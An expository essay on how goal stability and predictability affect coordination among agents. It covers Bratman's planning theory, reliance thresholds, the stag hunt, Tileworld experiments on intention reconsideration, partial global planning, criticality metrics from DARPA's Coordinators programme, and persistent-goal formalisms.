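# Goal Stability and Predictability in Coordination Among Intelligent Agents

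## Why a joint plan needs predictable partners

Agents coordinate when they fit their actions to each other's to bring about something neither would manage alone. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. Philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists who study coordination run into the same difficulty. An agent that keeps changing its mind is hard to work with, because others have already acted on what it meant to do, but one that never changes its mind goes wrong when circumstances change and its plan no longer fits them.

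Suppose a mason is building a wall with a window opening, and a carpenter is making the frame in a workshop across town. On Monday the mason says the opening will be 90 centimetres wide, and the carpenter buys timber and starts cutting. On Wednesday the mason changes the width to 110 centimetres to let in more light. On Friday he reduces it to 100 because the lintel for the wider opening costs too much. Each change may well be an improvement on the last, but the carpenter is left with timber cut to the wrong size.

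An agent's *goal* is the outcome it is trying to bring about. The mason's goal is a sound wall with a good window in it. An agent's *plan* is the set of actions it currently intends to take towards its goal. The two men have a *joint plan*, whose parts belong to different agents and depend on one another. If the mason promises a 90-centimetre opening, he makes a *commitment*, an undertaking by one agent (the debtor) to another (the creditor) to bring something about. When the carpenter cuts the frame to 90 centimetres, he is relying on the mason. *Reliance* means taking a course of action that is worthwhile only if a partner does its part. The carpenter would not be relying on the mason's figure if he made an adjustable frame that fit most openings tolerably but none well.

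Relying on someone differs from believing that he will deliver. Alonso, in *Planning on a prior intention*, argues that reliance, more than belief, is the attitude that lets an agent build further plans on an intention. The carpenter may think it only fairly likely that the mason will stick to 90, and cut anyway because the job is worth the risk. People can also think that a commitment exists when no one has made a promise. Bonalumi, Michael and Heintz, in *Perceiving commitments*, gave people short online stories in which one person let another down. Participants' moral judgments depended on whether both parties knew of the reliance, but not on whether anyone had acknowledged it aloud. Although the study did not observe people at work, its results suggest that bystanders may think a mason who silently watches the carpenter cut already owes him something. Bonalumi (2022), in *How we rely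 on each other*, says that relying on others opens up gains for both sides but leaves the one who relies exposed to the other's whims.

### Bratman's planning theory of intention

The best-known account of why agents should settle their plans in advance is the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Bratman treats intentions as parts of larger, partial plans that organise what an agent does over time and with other people. On a rival view, which he takes from Donald Davidson, an intention is something like the agent's current judgment of what it would be good to do, and it no longer binds the agent once that judgment changes. If a mason's intentions were of this kind, his partners would learn from his announcement on Monday what he favoured that day, but very little about what he would do later.

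Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons for agents to form intentions about the future instead of making every decision at the moment of action. Deliberation takes time and effort, so deciding ahead leaves less to work out later. Agents also need to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves. In his example, Bratman plans to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial because it leaves open how he will get to the airport, but it commits him to finding a way there. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he has also arranged to see an old friend that afternoon, so he only has to compare a taxi and a bus on speed and cost. His spouse can also plan to meet him on arrival.

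This works only if his plans are consistent with each other and with his beliefs, and if he fills in the missing steps in time. He also must not reconsider the flight every hour. Bratman therefore treats not reconsidering an intention as the default. An agent that has settled on something tends not to reconsider it unless its relevant beliefs or desires change, and to some extent it holds to its decision even when it gets new information.

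Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering takes time and disrupts other plans made around the choice, such as dinner at a table booked nearby or meeting a friend inside. If the benefit of switching doesn't justify the time and disruption, it is sensible to buy the ticket. Bratman concludes that an agent can reasonably act on an intention that it would, just as reasonably, have dropped had it reconsidered. Some discoveries do force an agent to reconsider, above all the discovery that the intended act has become impossible. For discoveries between the trivial and the decisive, agents mostly follow habit, and researchers have studied separately which rule would serve them best.

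Bratman's most relevant example for joint plans is two people agreeing to meet for lunch. If one of them knows that the other is slow to reconsider such arrangements, she will be more willing to make them and to go out of her way to keep them. How readily an agent reconsiders its plans therefore affects its value as a partner, and Bratman expects social pressure to push agents towards greater stability. People rely on their own stability in much the same way. Someone starting a book gives things up in the first year because she expects to still be writing it in the third.

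Bratman and the philosopher Edward McClennen disagreed about how firmly an agent should keep to its plans. Bratman insists that "reasonable stability is not stubbornness": an agent should reconsider a plan once it is obvious to the agent that it would do better to drop it, even allowing for the downsides of rethinking, unless it has some reason to distrust its own judgment. McClennen wanted more stability than this, and they debated the question through a puzzle due to Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, really intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin is not lethal but makes the drinker painfully sick. In the version they discuss, a machine also tests whether the person is capable of carrying out the intention. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is no reason left to drink. A rational agent can foresee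 this, so it cannot pass the test and does not get the money. McClennen's answer is to be the kind of agent that carries out its plans, and to drink the toxin. Bratman rejects this because he thinks an agent that keeps to a habit for its good results cannot sensibly follow it on an occasion when the results are plainly worse. J. J. C. Smart had made the same complaint about utilitarians who worship rules.

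The toxin puzzle is artificial, but anyone who relies on a partner is in roughly the billionaire's position. The carpenter wants a mason who will still build to 90 centimetres after the mason's own reasons for that width have lapsed. He would rather hire a mason who reasons as McClennen recommends than one who follows Bratman, at least until the width turns out to be a bad idea for everyone. Bratman allows that the answer may be different for people who design machines, because a designer can choose whichever strategy of reconsideration works best over the long run and build it in, without ever facing the choice to drink the toxin. He offers this as a conjecture, and it assumes that the designer justifies the rule and the machine only follows it. A machine that could consider what the rule was for, and whether it still served that purpose, would be in the same position as Bratman's reflective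 human agent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) collects the main objections to the theory. One is a dilemma about whether the good reasons for having stable habits also apply to each act done from habit. If they do, a foolish decision can create a reason for carrying itself out. If they don't, the agent has good reason to keep up a pattern of thought that is irrational case by case. Another objection is that an agent that resists reconsideration may also fail to notice when its moral reasons change. Coordination doesn't depend on resolving the dilemma, since the carpenter only needs to be able to count on the mason's steadiness, whether or not it is ultimately rational. The moral objection is harder to dismiss, because a partner's steadiness is worth having only while the plan is worth carrying out.

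### What exactly changes when an agent changes its mind

An agent can change its goal, its plan for reaching that goal, or only the way it carries out the plan. A mason who loses interest in the house and now wants only to finish by Friday, so that he can start a better-paid job, has changed his goal. If he still wants a good window but changes it from 90 centimetres to 110, he has changed his plan. If he lays the bricks from the left instead of the right, or works mornings instead of afternoons, he has changed only the execution. A change of goal or plan counts as a *revision* if others already knew of that goal or plan.

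A stable goal does not guarantee a stable plan, and often makes the plan less stable. Bratman remarks in a note that someone who intends to hit a target will normally change his aim if he learns that the target is somewhere else. Adjusting in this way is part of having the intention. Similarly, a mason who always wants as much light as the budget allows may revise the width of a window every time the price of lintels changes.

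A deeper change does not always do the partner more damage either. The mason who only wants to be done by Friday may still build the opening at 90, which does the carpenter no harm. A mason whose goal and plan have both held firm may lay his bricks carelessly and leave the opening two centimetres too narrow for the frame. The carpenter needs to know whether the particular thing he is building on will hold. The *revision rate*, written h, is therefore the probability, per time step, that an agent revises the particular thing its partner relies on. It should include plans that lapse without anyone deciding to drop them, because a carpenter who has already cut his timber sees no difference between a lapsed plan and a reconsidered one. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that Bratman's norm of stability needs a companion norm, which he calls plasticity,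 mainly for cases where agents abandon a plan without reconsidering it.

An agent can also lower its revision rate by announcing less. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, stresses that people usually settle only the outline of a plan and trust themselves to settle the rest later. A mason who has said only that the north wall will have a window can choose its width next week without revising anything, but the carpenter cannot start on the window until then.

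### Stability and predictability

*Goal stability* is how long an agent keeps the same goal, and under what pressure it gives that goal up. *Predictability* is how accurately others can forecast what the agent will do. The two are easy to confuse because the agents people find reliable tend to have both.

Goal stability and predictability don't always go together. A mason who works on one house in odd weeks and another in even weeks changes goals every seven days, but he is predictable if he posts his calendar on the door, because the carpenter can plan deliveries around it. A mason with one fixed goal can still be very hard to predict if he keeps it to himself. If his goal is to use up a stock of odd-sized bricks in his yard, it explains everything he does, but the carpenter sees only openings of 87, 104 and then 93 centimetres and can't find a pattern in them.

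*Responsiveness*, which is how quickly an agent changes its plan when circumstances change, need not make an agent unpredictable either. If the mason always goes to 110 when the long lintel drops below a certain price, and the carpenter knows the rule and can look up the price, the carpenter can predict the change about as well as the mason can. A responsive agent becomes hard to predict when its partner cannot see the circumstances or does not know the rule.

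A partner needs predictability, and stability is one way to provide it. Its practical advantage over the other ways is that a partner only has to learn one fact, once, to predict an agent that doesn't change. Predicting an agent that follows a timetable or a conditional rule takes more knowledge, and someone has to keep that knowledge up to date.

### When reliance pays

The carpenter's choice between cutting to 90 and making the adjustable frame can be put as a small calculation. Let R be what relying brings him if the mason delivers, and let it bring him nothing if the mason does not. Let s be the value of the safe option, which he gets whatever the mason does. If p is the probability that the mason delivers, relying is worth p × R on average. It beats or equals the safe option when

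p × R ≥ s, that is, when p ≥ s/R.

This is the *reliance condition*. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two payoffs. If the safe option is nearly as good as the joint one, the carpenter should rely only on a partner who is nearly certain to follow through, but a less reliable partner is enough if the safe option is much worse.

Where does p come from? Suppose that in each time step, say a working day, the mason revises the width with probability h, and that what happens on one day has no bearing on the next. He gets through one day without a revision with probability 1 − h, through two days with probability (1 − h) × (1 − h), and so on. Let L be the *lead time*, the number of steps between the moment the carpenter starts cutting and the moment the opening is there to receive the frame. Then

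p = (1 − h)^L.

With R = 10 and s = 6, the carpenter needs p to be at least 0.6. These figures and the revision rates in the table are illustrative. In the table's last row, the frame has to suit three people, perhaps the mason, the glazier cutting the pane and the plasterer setting the depth of the reveal. If any of them revises, the frame is scrap, so p becomes (1 − h)^(3L).

| Revision rate per step (h) | Partners who must all hold | Longest lead time at which reliance pays | p at that lead time | p one step later |
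|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 4 steps | 0.656 | 0.590 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 9 steps | 0.630 | 0.599 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 3 steps | 0.630 | 0.540 |

A mason who keeps his word on nine days out of ten is still not predictable enough for the carpenter to cut a frame to his figure if the frame takes five days to make. Halving the mason's revision rate, h, roughly doubles the longest lead time over which the carpenter should rely on him. For small h, this limit is close to ln(R/s)/h, or about 0.51/h with these payoffs. If n partners must all hold, the limit is divided by n, so large joint plans are fragile even when everyone in them is fairly steady.

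The result depends on how much is lost when the plan fails. If a revision also spoils timber worth 2, relying on a mason who changes his mind yields −2 instead of 0, and the threshold rises from 0.6 to 8/12, or about 0.67. The longest workable lead time then falls from 4 steps to 3 at h = 0.10, and from 9 to 7 at h = 0.05.

The formula also shows what can be improved. The mason can revise less often. The carpenter can shorten the lead time, for instance by waiting to cut the long pieces until the brickwork has reached the sill. Or the mason can quote a probability of delivery and commit to that instead of to the delivery itself.

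The result depends heavily on the assumption that the partners revise independently. If all three revise only when the client changes her mind, they revise together, and if she does so with probability 0.05 a day, reliance stays worthwhile for 9 steps rather than 3. The constant revision rate is also a simplification, since a mason may waver for a week and then change almost nothing once the bricks are up. The formula is wrong for the man with the calendar on his door, because p is close to 1 up to the posted date and close to 0 after it.

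The carpenter may also not know h. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the mason never revises and that he revises at a rate of 0.20. Relying on the mason is then worthwhile for up to 7 steps, rather than the 4 suggested by the average rate of 0.10, because the chance that the mason never revises stays the same however long the lead time.

### The stag hunt

So far, only the carpenter has had anything at stake. In most joint plans, each side relies on the other, so each side's doubts give the other a reason to hold back.

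The standard model of this problem is the stag hunt, a game that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who described stag hunters who are each tempted to chase a passing hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, assigns payoffs to the choices. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, two who hunt stag together get 4 each, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. David Hume's two men in a rowing boat are in the same position, since they get where they want to go only if both row, and a man who rows alone tires himself out for nothing.

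This is the reliance condition with R = 4 and s = 3, so a hunter should hunt stag only if he thinks the chance that the other will do so is at least 3/4. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so assumes even odds, expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and hunts hare. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the game involves no conflict of interest. Both hunters prefer hunting stag together to any other outcome, and neither gains by switching to hare once both are doing so. But both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, and a hunter who switches to stag alone does worse. Skyrms writes that reaching the better outcome takes "a measure of trust".

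That trust falls quickly as the revision rate rises. If each hunter has a 0.10 probability of revising at each step, an agreement to hunt the stag is worth acting on only if it is made at most 2 steps before the hunt. At a probability of 0.05, the limit is 5 steps.

Doubt can prevent a joint hunt even when it is unjustified. Suppose one hunter is completely reliable, but the other thinks there is only a 70 per cent chance that she will turn up. He then does better hunting hare. If she knows what he believes, she can work out that he will hunt hare, so she does too, though she would never have deserted him. Each then sees the other hunting hare and has no reason to trust the other more next time. Bratman's account of acting together contains a similar mechanism. In his model, each partner's intention is set to persist if, and only if, the other's does, which gives each some ground for trusting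 the other to carry on. But the same dependence means that one partner's loss of confidence can lead both to give up.

As with the carpenter, a joint plan is less likely to succeed when it depends on more people. Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not. Suppose each of a hunter's companions turns up nine times in ten. If he needs two of them to catch a stag, the chance that both turn up is 0.81, and with Skyrms's payoffs he should hunt the stag. If he needs three, the chance falls to 0.73 and he should hunt hares instead.

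Repetition can also turn a situation with a real conflict of interest into a stag hunt. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma in which each round has a 0.6 chance of being followed by another, and each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects and then defects from then on. Two conditional cooperators get 7.5 each, and two defectors get 5 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 4 and the defector 7. Cooperation is now the best reply to cooperation, so players no longer gain by defecting against a cooperator. Whether to cooperate depends on how reliable they expect the other player to be, and it is worth trying for anyone who puts the chance of meeting a cooperator at 2/3 or more.

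In the models Skyrms reviews where hunters meet at random and occasionally switch strategy by chance, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. He then describes a group with a central figure, the Huntsman, who hunts with everyone and revises his strategy much less often than the rest. If the Huntsman switches to stag, everyone is probably hunting stag within two rounds, and over the long run the group hunts stag about half the time. It spends the other half hunting hare, because the Huntsman is equally capable of switching back and taking the others with him. A steady central partner gives the others a strategy to adjust to, but this helps them only when he hunts stag.

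Hunters do better when they can choose their partners. In a model by Skyrms and Robin Pemantle, agents learn from experience whom to hunt with, and the stag hunters come to seek out one another. If agents change partners quickly and strategies slowly, and sometimes copy whoever is doing best, the hare hunters gradually switch to hunting stag. Similarly, in the lunch example, people make more plans with those who keep them.

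## How often an agent should reconsider its plan

A mason who rethinks the width of a window every hour will probably change it more often than one who rethinks it once a week. How often an agent reconsiders its plan therefore helps determine its revision rate. Bratman noted that the designer of an artificial agent can decide in advance how often it reconsiders. Around 1990, computer scientists began running experiments to find the best strategy for reconsidering, starting with agents that had no partners.

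### Tileworld

*Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulated robot in a world that changes unpredictably. The robot moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles, and scores points by bringing tiles to holes. Tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear at rates the experimenter chooses. A hole may vanish when the robot is two squares away, and a better one may open just behind the robot. The world keeps changing while the robot thinks, so the robot can miss a hole by thinking too much as well as by thinking too little. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best rule for when the robot should think depends largely on the kind of world it is in.

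Pollack says in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* that Tileworld is highly artificial by design. She and her colleagues gave up realism, at least in the short run, so they could vary one feature of the world at a time.

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compares bold and cautious agents in a simplified Tileworld. A *bold* agent finishes its current plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* agent reconsiders before every step. Researchers score such agents by their *effectiveness*, the points an agent earned divided by the points it could have earned. Kinny and Georgeff found that performance depended on how often the agent reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much the agent knew about it and how reliably its actions worked.

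Pollack repeated and extended their work in a richer Tileworld, where the robot also had to keep itself fueled and earned more for a tile that matched the shape of the hole. Her robots used *filtering*. Once a robot adopted a goal, it ignored new options that conflicted with it unless they looked important enough to trigger an override. She tested 14 filter strengths and 11 rates of change, and ran each combination 51 times for 80,000 clock ticks. A tick is the time the robot takes to move one square.

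At every rate of change, the most committed robot did better on average than the least committed one. The gap widened up to moderate rates of change and then narrowed, and it was not statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds. Pollack explains this pattern by noting that faster change increases both the losses from deliberating and the losses from filtering out good options. In a slow world, few new options come up and the robot has time to consider them, so filtering helps little. In a faster world, holes disappear while the robot is thinking, so filtering helps more. In the fastest worlds, the robot can finish only a small share of the available tasks, so it loses more when the filter screens out a good one. Pollack also found that beyond a certain level, extra commitment brought no further gain.

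### Where the ranking reverses

Commitment never did harm in Pollack's experiments, but in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge found conditions in which it does. They used a simpler version of Tileworld, in which the agent only had to reach a hole to score. They ran a bold agent and a cautious agent, each alone on a 20-by-20 grid, and varied *dynamism*, the pace of the world relative to the agent's own, from 1 to 80. Planning took 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps, depending on the experiment.

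When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, but the cautious agent did better once dynamism rose above about 28. When planning took time, the cautious agent's performance fell the most. With a planning time of four steps, a bold agent reaches a hole ten squares away in 14 steps, four to plan and ten to walk. A cautious agent replans before each of its ten moves, so it needs 50 steps, and the hole may well have disappeared by then.

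In a fast-changing world, the cautious agent therefore does better only if it can reconsider quickly. That may be why Pollack saw no reversal, since her robots used up time when they deliberated. However, the two studies measured the world's rate of change differently, so a dynamism of 28 in one has no exact equivalent in the other.

The cautious agent did worse in slow worlds even when planning was free, which is puzzling because replanning should then have lost it nothing. Schut and Wooldridge say only that this fits the intuition that an agent should stick to its plan when little is likely to change. A possible cause is that their agents always head for the nearest hole, so an agent that replans at every step may keep turning aside for new holes while older ones expire.

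In an earlier study, Schut and Wooldridge also varied how much of the world the agent could see and how reliably an action led to the same result. The bold agent again did better when planning took no time, though its lead almost disappeared in worlds that changed very fast. Reconsidering should help less when an agent sees only the squares around it, because it will often have learned nothing new since it last thought. But if its steps sometimes take it to the wrong square, reconsidering should help more, since its plan can fail even when no hole has moved, and an agent that never checks will go on following the failed plan.

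### Deciding whether to think

A designer fixes the behaviour of both bold and cautious agents in advance. Schut and Wooldridge wanted an agent that could choose for itself how committed to be. They worked with belief-desire-intention agents, a design that grew out of Bratman's theory. Such an agent repeatedly observes the world, updates its beliefs and decides whether to reconsider its intentions. If it reconsiders, it chooses its intentions again and makes a new plan if the old one is no longer suitable. Either way, it then carries out the next step of its plan. Ideally, it would reconsider exactly when doing so would change its intentions.

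An agent can't know this without doing the thinking that it hopes to avoid, so it has to estimate. Schut and Wooldridge borrowed a method from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treat thinking as one more action the agent could take. The agent compares the next step of its current plan with the step it would expect to take after thinking again:

net value of thinking = (expected value of the revised step − expected value of the planned step) − cost of the time spent thinking.

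If the net value is positive the agent thinks, and otherwise it acts. Schut and Wooldridge turned this into a very simple rule for Tileworld. Let d be the distance to the hole the agent is heading for, D the average distance from the agent to a square on the grid, and n the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. The agent keeps walking as long as

d ≤ D/n.

The right-hand side is a rough guess at how far away the nearest new hole will be. If D is 10 and the agent's target is 4 squares away, the agent keeps walking when it expects two new holes, because the guess is 10/2 = 5 squares, farther than the target. When it expects three, the guess falls to about 3.3 and it stops to reconsider its plan. The agent knows only how fast the world changes on average, not when or where holes will appear.

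When planning took no time, this adaptive agent beat both the bold and the cautious agent at every level of dynamism. As planning took longer, its effectiveness approached the bold agent's, but it made far fewer moves. It also became less committed to its plans as the world changed faster.

The agent also became less committed as planning took longer, which is harder to defend. Schut and Wooldridge argue that more happens during a long planning period, so the agent has reason to replan sooner. But their Tileworld rule doesn't count the time spent thinking as a loss, although their general formula does. An agent that counted this loss would have a reason to replan less often when planning was slow, and it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger. They also assumed that the agent knows the rate of change in advance and that this rate stays constant.

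Later writers have not settled the question. van Zee and Icard tested several strategies for reasoning about reasoning in Tileworld. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani asks the philosophical question of when an artificial agent ought to undo an intention it has committed to.

### Why a team should revise less often

In all these experiments, only the agent itself loses work when it changes its mind. If the robot turns away from one hole towards another, it wastes the steps it has walked, but no other agent has done work that relied on its plan. An agent with partners also has to tell them about each revision, they have to work out new plans, and some of what they have already done may be useless.

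A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an agent revises its plan every T steps. A fresh plan fits the world perfectly, but the plan gets worse as it ages, and each further step of age adds an amount a to the loss per step. If one revision costs c, the average loss per step is

c/T + aT/2.

The first term falls as T grows, because the agent revises less often, and the second rises, because the agent works with older plans. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, at T = √(2c/a). If each revision also causes a loss of k to each of n partners, the total loss per revision becomes c + nk, and the best interval grows to √(2(c + nk)/a).

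In the table, the revision costs the agent 1 and each partner 3, and a is 0.08. All the figures are illustrative.

| Partners | Cost of one revision to everyone | Best interval between revisions | Loss per step at that interval | Loss per step if the agent revises every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 steps | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 steps | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 16 | 20 steps | 1.60 | 3.40 |

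An agent does best for itself by revising its plan every five steps. If it does the same in a team of six, the team loses more than twice as much as it needs to. The agent would not learn this from its own experience, because its partners bear the extra loss. The model also leaves out partners who stop relying on the agent because p has fallen below s/R.

The model treats every reconsideration as a revision, but an agent can reconsider its plan and keep it. The mason can rethink the window's width every evening without troubling the carpenter, as long as he changes it only when the gain exceeds the combined loss to both of them. In the example with one partner, he would reconsider as often as he likes but revise only for an improvement worth more than 4. This lets an agent catch the rare large improvement without making its partner adjust to all the small ones.

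A change of plan also does more harm to the partner the later it comes. A new width means only a phone call for the carpenter if he hasn't cut anything yet, but once he has finished the frame, that work is wasted. An agent with partners therefore has good reason to do most of its rethinking early.

### Partial global planning

Durfee and Lesser developed a way for agents to weigh these drawbacks as they work. Lesser traces it to his work with colleagues on networks of problem solvers in which no agent has all the information it needs for its own part of the problem, so the agents exchange partial results as they go. Such agents can easily interfere with each other. One remedy was to give each agent a fixed role in an organisation, but the others can't tell from an agent's role what it is about to do at a particular moment. For that, they need up-to-date information about its plans.

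*Predictability Versus Responsiveness* (Durfee and Lesser, 1988) describes how agents can share that information through *partial global planning*. Each agent makes a local plan for its own work and tells the others what it currently intends. The agents use these messages to build partial global plans, which specify how they will cooperate and where their work will meet. If the mason, the carpenter and the glazier worked this way, the mason would need to know that the frame will be 90 centimetres wide and will arrive on Thursday, but not how the carpenter makes his joints.

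Then something changes, and one agent's local plan no longer matches what the others expect. The agents must decide whether to spend time and effort rebuilding the joint plan or keep working predictably with one that is slightly out of date. Durfee and Lesser argue that the outdated plan may be the better choice because everyone's actions still fit together, even though it no longer describes the best way to do the work.

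The agents need a threshold for how large a deviation must be before anyone announces it. If the mason is running a day late and tells the other two, each might spend half a day rearranging other jobs to save a few hours of waiting. They would do better to keep to the old schedule and wait. If he is running two weeks late, the frame and the glass will arrive long before there is a wall to put them in, so rearranging is worth the half day. If the threshold is very low, small changes can set off further small changes in other people's plans, but if it is very high, agents will go on planning around work that isn't going to happen.

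A joint plan that only some agents have updated can be worse than either the old plan or the new one. If the mason changes the window's width from 90 centimetres to 110 and tells only the carpenter, the glazier will cut a pane for the old window. All three would have been better off keeping the 90-centimetre width, even though none of them thought it ideal.

Durfee and Lesser showed that the balance between predictability and responsiveness affected how a simulated network of problem solvers behaved. They treat the balance as something the agents can adjust to their circumstances, much as Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent adjusts its commitment. Unlike a lone agent, though, an agent in a network has to consider whether a new plan is better than the old one by enough to justify everyone's adjustment.

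### The Coordinators experiments

In the 2000s, researchers ran a much larger test in Coordinators, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA set up to develop software that would help units in the field adapt their mission plans as the situation changed. Maheswaran and Szekely (2008), in *Criticality Metrics for Distributed Plan and Schedule Management*, give a small example of the problem. Four agents have to evaluate a system. A is to run experiments, B is to analyse the results, and C and D are to hold a review meeting at 9 in the morning. Then A's hardware fails. B runs the experiments on his own machine, but they take so long that he can't finish the analysis before the deadline. C can do the analysis faster, but not if he goes to the meeting at 9, so he and D move it to 4 in the afternoon.

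One failure changed the plans of all four agents, and the evaluation would have failed if any of the other three had kept its original plan. A team that revised as little as possible would do badly here.

The test problems were far larger, with 25 to 100 agents. Each agent began with a schedule from a central planner but could see only its own part of the task. Activities took uncertain amounts of time and sometimes failed, and some could succeed only after others had. In such a task, one overrun can make dozens of other activities worthless, so agents run a serious risk when they change a plan without understanding what depends on it.

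Maheswaran, Szekely and colleagues dealt with this risk in *Predictability & Criticality Metrics for Coordination in Complex Environments* by allowing an agent to make only changes whose consequences it could foresee. "Predictability" in the title refers to this foresight, not to how well partners can forecast the agent. For example, an idle agent could add one activity to its own schedule if that activity could start at once. If a scheduled activity became ready in the meantime, the agent dropped the addition, so it could not delay anything already in the schedule. The restriction may rule out the best available change.

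Each agent used measures of *criticality* to choose among the permitted changes. The most important is the *backbone value* of an activity, an estimate of the probability that the whole mission will fail if that activity fails. The mission has a value of 1. If every part of a task must succeed, each part has the same value as the task. If any one part is enough, the task's value is divided equally among the parts that can still succeed. In the four-agent example, either A or B can run the experiments, so the activity has a value of 1/2 for each. When A's hardware fails, B's value rises to 1. The *backbreaker value* estimates the probability that the mission will fail if an activity succeeds, since some activities make others impossible.

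Each agent passes these values to whoever is responsible for the neighbouring tasks, so an agent can learn that the mission depends on one of its activities even if the reason lies in a part of the plan it cannot see. In effect, the backbone value measures how much the team depends on an agent. Maheswaran and colleagues compare this to a well-trained football team, whose players can see what matters without renegotiating who will do what.

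Criticality-Sensitive Coordination was compared by its developers with two rival systems and several simple rules, on 416 problems written by an independent group. Scores are scaled so that the best result on each problem is 100.

| What the agents could change | Average score |
|---|---|
| Start times only, apart from dropping activities that could no longer succeed | 38 |
| Broad changes, chosen by working out the best action for many possible future states | 56 |
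| When idle, add the activity with the highest potential value and let it delay scheduled work | 60 |
| When idle, add a random activity and drop it if scheduled work is ready | 77 |
| Broad changes to the schedule, negotiated with partners | 80 |
| When idle, add the activity the criticality measures favour and drop it if scheduled work is ready | 97 |
| The full Criticality-Sensitive Coordination system | 98 |

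Agents that kept to the original schedule did worst, as the four-agent example suggests. Surprisingly, agents that added activities at random did almost as well as one of the two sophisticated rival rescheduling systems and much better than the other. Maheswaran and colleagues think that the sophisticated systems often misjudged whether a change was an improvement, and that these mistakes cancelled out their gains. Both systems relied on approximations that can hide serious risks. For example, an activity that takes either 1 step or 11, with equal odds, takes 6 on average. An agent that plans with the average will fit it into a gap of 8 steps and overrun half the time.

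Protecting scheduled work explains only part of the result, and knowing which activities mattered to the team had a larger effect. When Maheswaran and colleagues let the random additions delay scheduled activities, the average score stayed at 77. Choosing the additions by criticality instead raised it to 97. On problems where many activities interfered with others, agents that made random additions scored only 52, agents that added nothing scored 80, and agents that used the criticality measures scored 96.

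The systems also differed in how often they reconsidered. Maheswaran and Szekely note that the rivals looked for a new plan only when events had taken them outside the situations they had prepared for, and then considered sweeping changes. Agents in the winning system updated their measures after every event and constantly looked for small changes. They could drop an activity that no longer contributed anything, add one, or swap one for an alternative. They ruled out a swap if the alternative failed to enable something the original enabled, or if it blocked something useful. These agents were cautious in Kinny and Georgeff's sense, because they reconsidered constantly, but their revisions kept most of what their partners were counting on.

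The comparison can't separate the effect of frequent small changes from the effect of better information, because the winning system had both. Its designers also wrote the papers, although the main test problems came from outsiders. On a slightly larger set of 448 independent problems, their system got the best score on 436 of them.

Criticality-Sensitive Coordination did badly on one set of problems. Each team had also submitted problems meant to show off its own approach. One team's agents worked out the best action for many possible future states, and on that team's problems its system scored 88 while Criticality-Sensitive Coordination scored 24. Maheswaran and Szekely explain that these problems were fairly small and that the chance events in each affected only a single agent. An agent in that position can work out the best plan from its own knowledge, so it gains little from restricting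 itself to small, safe changes.

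## Commitments that say when an agent may withdraw

A mason who reconsiders his plans only on Sundays may still drop the window on any Sunday, for any reason. The carpenter knows when the plan could change, but not what would cause a change or whether the mason would tell him. A commitment is easier to rely on if it says in advance when the agent who made it may withdraw and what that agent must do on withdrawing. Around 1990, computer scientists began writing rules for withdrawal precisely enough for a program to follow.

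### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, specified how committed an agent is to a goal by spelling out the conditions under which it can drop that goal. In their theory, an agent has a *persistent goal* p, held for a reason q, if

- it believes that p is not yet true,
- it wants p to become true, and
- it goes on wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds.

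Suppose the mason has a persistent goal of making the 90-centimetre opening because the client wants a window. He may stop when he has finished the opening, when he finds that the wall can't take one, or when the client no longer wants the window. He may not stop just because another builder offers him more money. If the carpenter trusts the mason to work this way, he can estimate the mason's revision rate from what he knows about the wall and the client.

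How easily the mason can withdraw depends on q, his reason for doing the job. If q is only that he feels like doing it, he can walk away whenever the feeling passes and still satisfy the definition. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, suggest using q for an expiry date or an unresolvable disagreement. They also say it would be better to give goals changeable priorities, so that an agent could drop a goal that conflicts with a more important one. That would let the mason take the better job, but the carpenter would have to know the mason's priorities as well.

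### When one partner drops the goal silently

Matching persistent goals are not enough to make two agents a reliable team. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes show this with two drivers. A leads and B follows until B recognizes his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. On the way, A realizes that he doesn't know where B lives. He now believes the goal is impossible, so he drops it, as the definition of a persistent goal allows. His intention doesn't require him to tell B, and he speeds off, leaving B puzzled.

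The possibility of this can break up the convoy even if neither driver would ever do it. When A makes an unexpected turn, B may conclude that A has given up and look for another way home. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may assume that B now knows the way and drive on. Even if each reads the other correctly, neither can be sure that the other will read him correctly. Levesque and colleagues therefore argue that individual intentions are not enough to make a convoy.

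Treating the team as a single agent doesn't fix this. The members would then drop the goal only when they had the *mutual belief* that it was achieved or impossible, meaning that they all believed it, all believed that the others believed it, and so on without end. But A usually finds out before B, and once he believes the goal is impossible, he can't keep pursuing it while he waits for B to find out. The commitment also can't lapse whenever mutual belief breaks down, because any doubt about a partner would then end it.

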